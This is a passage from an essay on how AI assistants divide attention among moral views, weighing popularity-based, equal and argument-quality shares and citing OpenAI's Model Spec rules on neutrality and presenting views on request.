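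Views that are rare in every group raise a different problem because most people won't ask for a view they have never heard of. A mixed default that matched the American public would present the objection to eating meat to about one user in 25. That user might take it for the model's settled advice, and the other 24 would learn nothing about it. Describing the objection alongside other views in every answer would inform all 25 users, but the developer would still have to decide how much of the answer to give each view.

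### Who should set the shares?

A developer could represent moral views in proportion to their popularity, giving a view held by 4% of people 4% of the responses or 4% of the space. This is clearly right for simulating a group, where the aim is to match real people. For moral advice, the strongest objection is that popularity is a poor guide to whether a view is right. When few people opposed slavery, the rule would have given their view very little room. If many people form their views by talking to assistants, the rule could also help keep unpopular views unpopular. The developer also has to choose which population to match, and the view that gambling is wrong would get a very different share if that population were Indonesians rather than Australians.

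Equal shares avoid the need to count how many people hold each view, but they depend on how someone divides up the views. If the options on assisted dying are "allow it" and "forbid it", opponents get half. If the list splits "allow it" into "allow it for the dying" and "allow it for any adult who asks", opponents get a third, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever writes the list also has to exclude some views, since few people would give a defence of genocide the same space as its condemnation. Excluding views requires judging their merit, which equal shares were meant to avoid.

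If each view's share depended on the quality of its arguments, a rare but well-defended view would get more attention than its popularity would give it. The objection to eating meat would probably benefit. But people also disagree about the premises of moral arguments. A judge who doesn't believe that killing pollutes the killer will call an argument from that belief weak, even if the conclusion follows. The judge would probably be a language model, and its own post-training would have shaped which arguments it rates highly.

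OpenAI (2025) combined two of these rules in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Evidence often can't settle a moral dispute, so on moral questions the attention a position gets will tend to depend on how widely it is accepted. The rule is then close to dividing space by population share, except that the assistant must still use a minority position's space to give the best arguments for it.

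A reasonable compromise for advice would be to give every view that passes a basic test of argument enough space for a reader to understand its main reason. The remaining space could be divided according to how widely each view is accepted. Somebody would still have to apply the test, but a judge who only decides which views to leave out has less influence than one who ranks them all.

Developers could ask the public to review model behaviour. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to do this in areas where values differ. About a third lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English. They reviewed prompts and responses that OpenAI had selected in advance. Like a national poll of the same size, such a panel would include enough people with a view held by 1% of people for developers to list it, but too few for them to learn much about the reasoning behind it.

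### What outsiders can use

Public base checkpoints let anyone bypass the developer's choices. Researchers can sample thousands of answers, train probes, compare the model with its post-trained version, or retrain it. Sorensen and colleagues retrained three public base models and released the results. They suggest using a base model instead of an ordinary post-trained one, where possible, when it is important that the model match a particular user and give well-calibrated probabilities. However, whoever uses a base model has to supply good examples and put up with rambling and sometimes offensive output.

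Developers restrict access to the base versions of many commercial models. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies could offer highly steerable models that still respect safety limits. A company could, for instance, offer a spectrum-tuned model behind its usual filters. It could also publish its base model's opinion distributions on contested questions, which would let outsiders check what post-training had changed, but not study the reasons behind a view.

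Everyone else depends on what the finished assistant will say on request. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should generally answer a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should plainly condemn fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide. But when asked, it should generally present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and a developer can have it answer as a committed opponent of affirmative action. Under the same document, refusing to discuss a polarising topic counts as a kind of agenda.

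Under these rules, the assistant is neutral by default but will present a particular view on request, which suits most people who can name or describe their view. Two limits affect minority moral positions in particular. First, the assistant must not demean people for characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation, and it may apply this rule to the whole of a request for the moral case against homosexuality. Second, the assistant may add its own reservations. In the document's example, a user asks it to argue that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved reply starts by recalling the millions of deaths he caused. That is sensible for Stalin, but a religious objection to blood transfusions with a similar preface would no longer present the view as a believer would.

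The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". If so, the permission to argue for unpopular views has probably survived in some form.

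Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Model Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants. This could matter a great deal for people with minority views. If an assistant has stored a user's objection to eating meat, it can respect that objection without a reminder. But if it has stored only that the user is a Democrat or a climate activist, its answers may reflect the group's usual opinions, and a user who disagrees with them would have to correct it.
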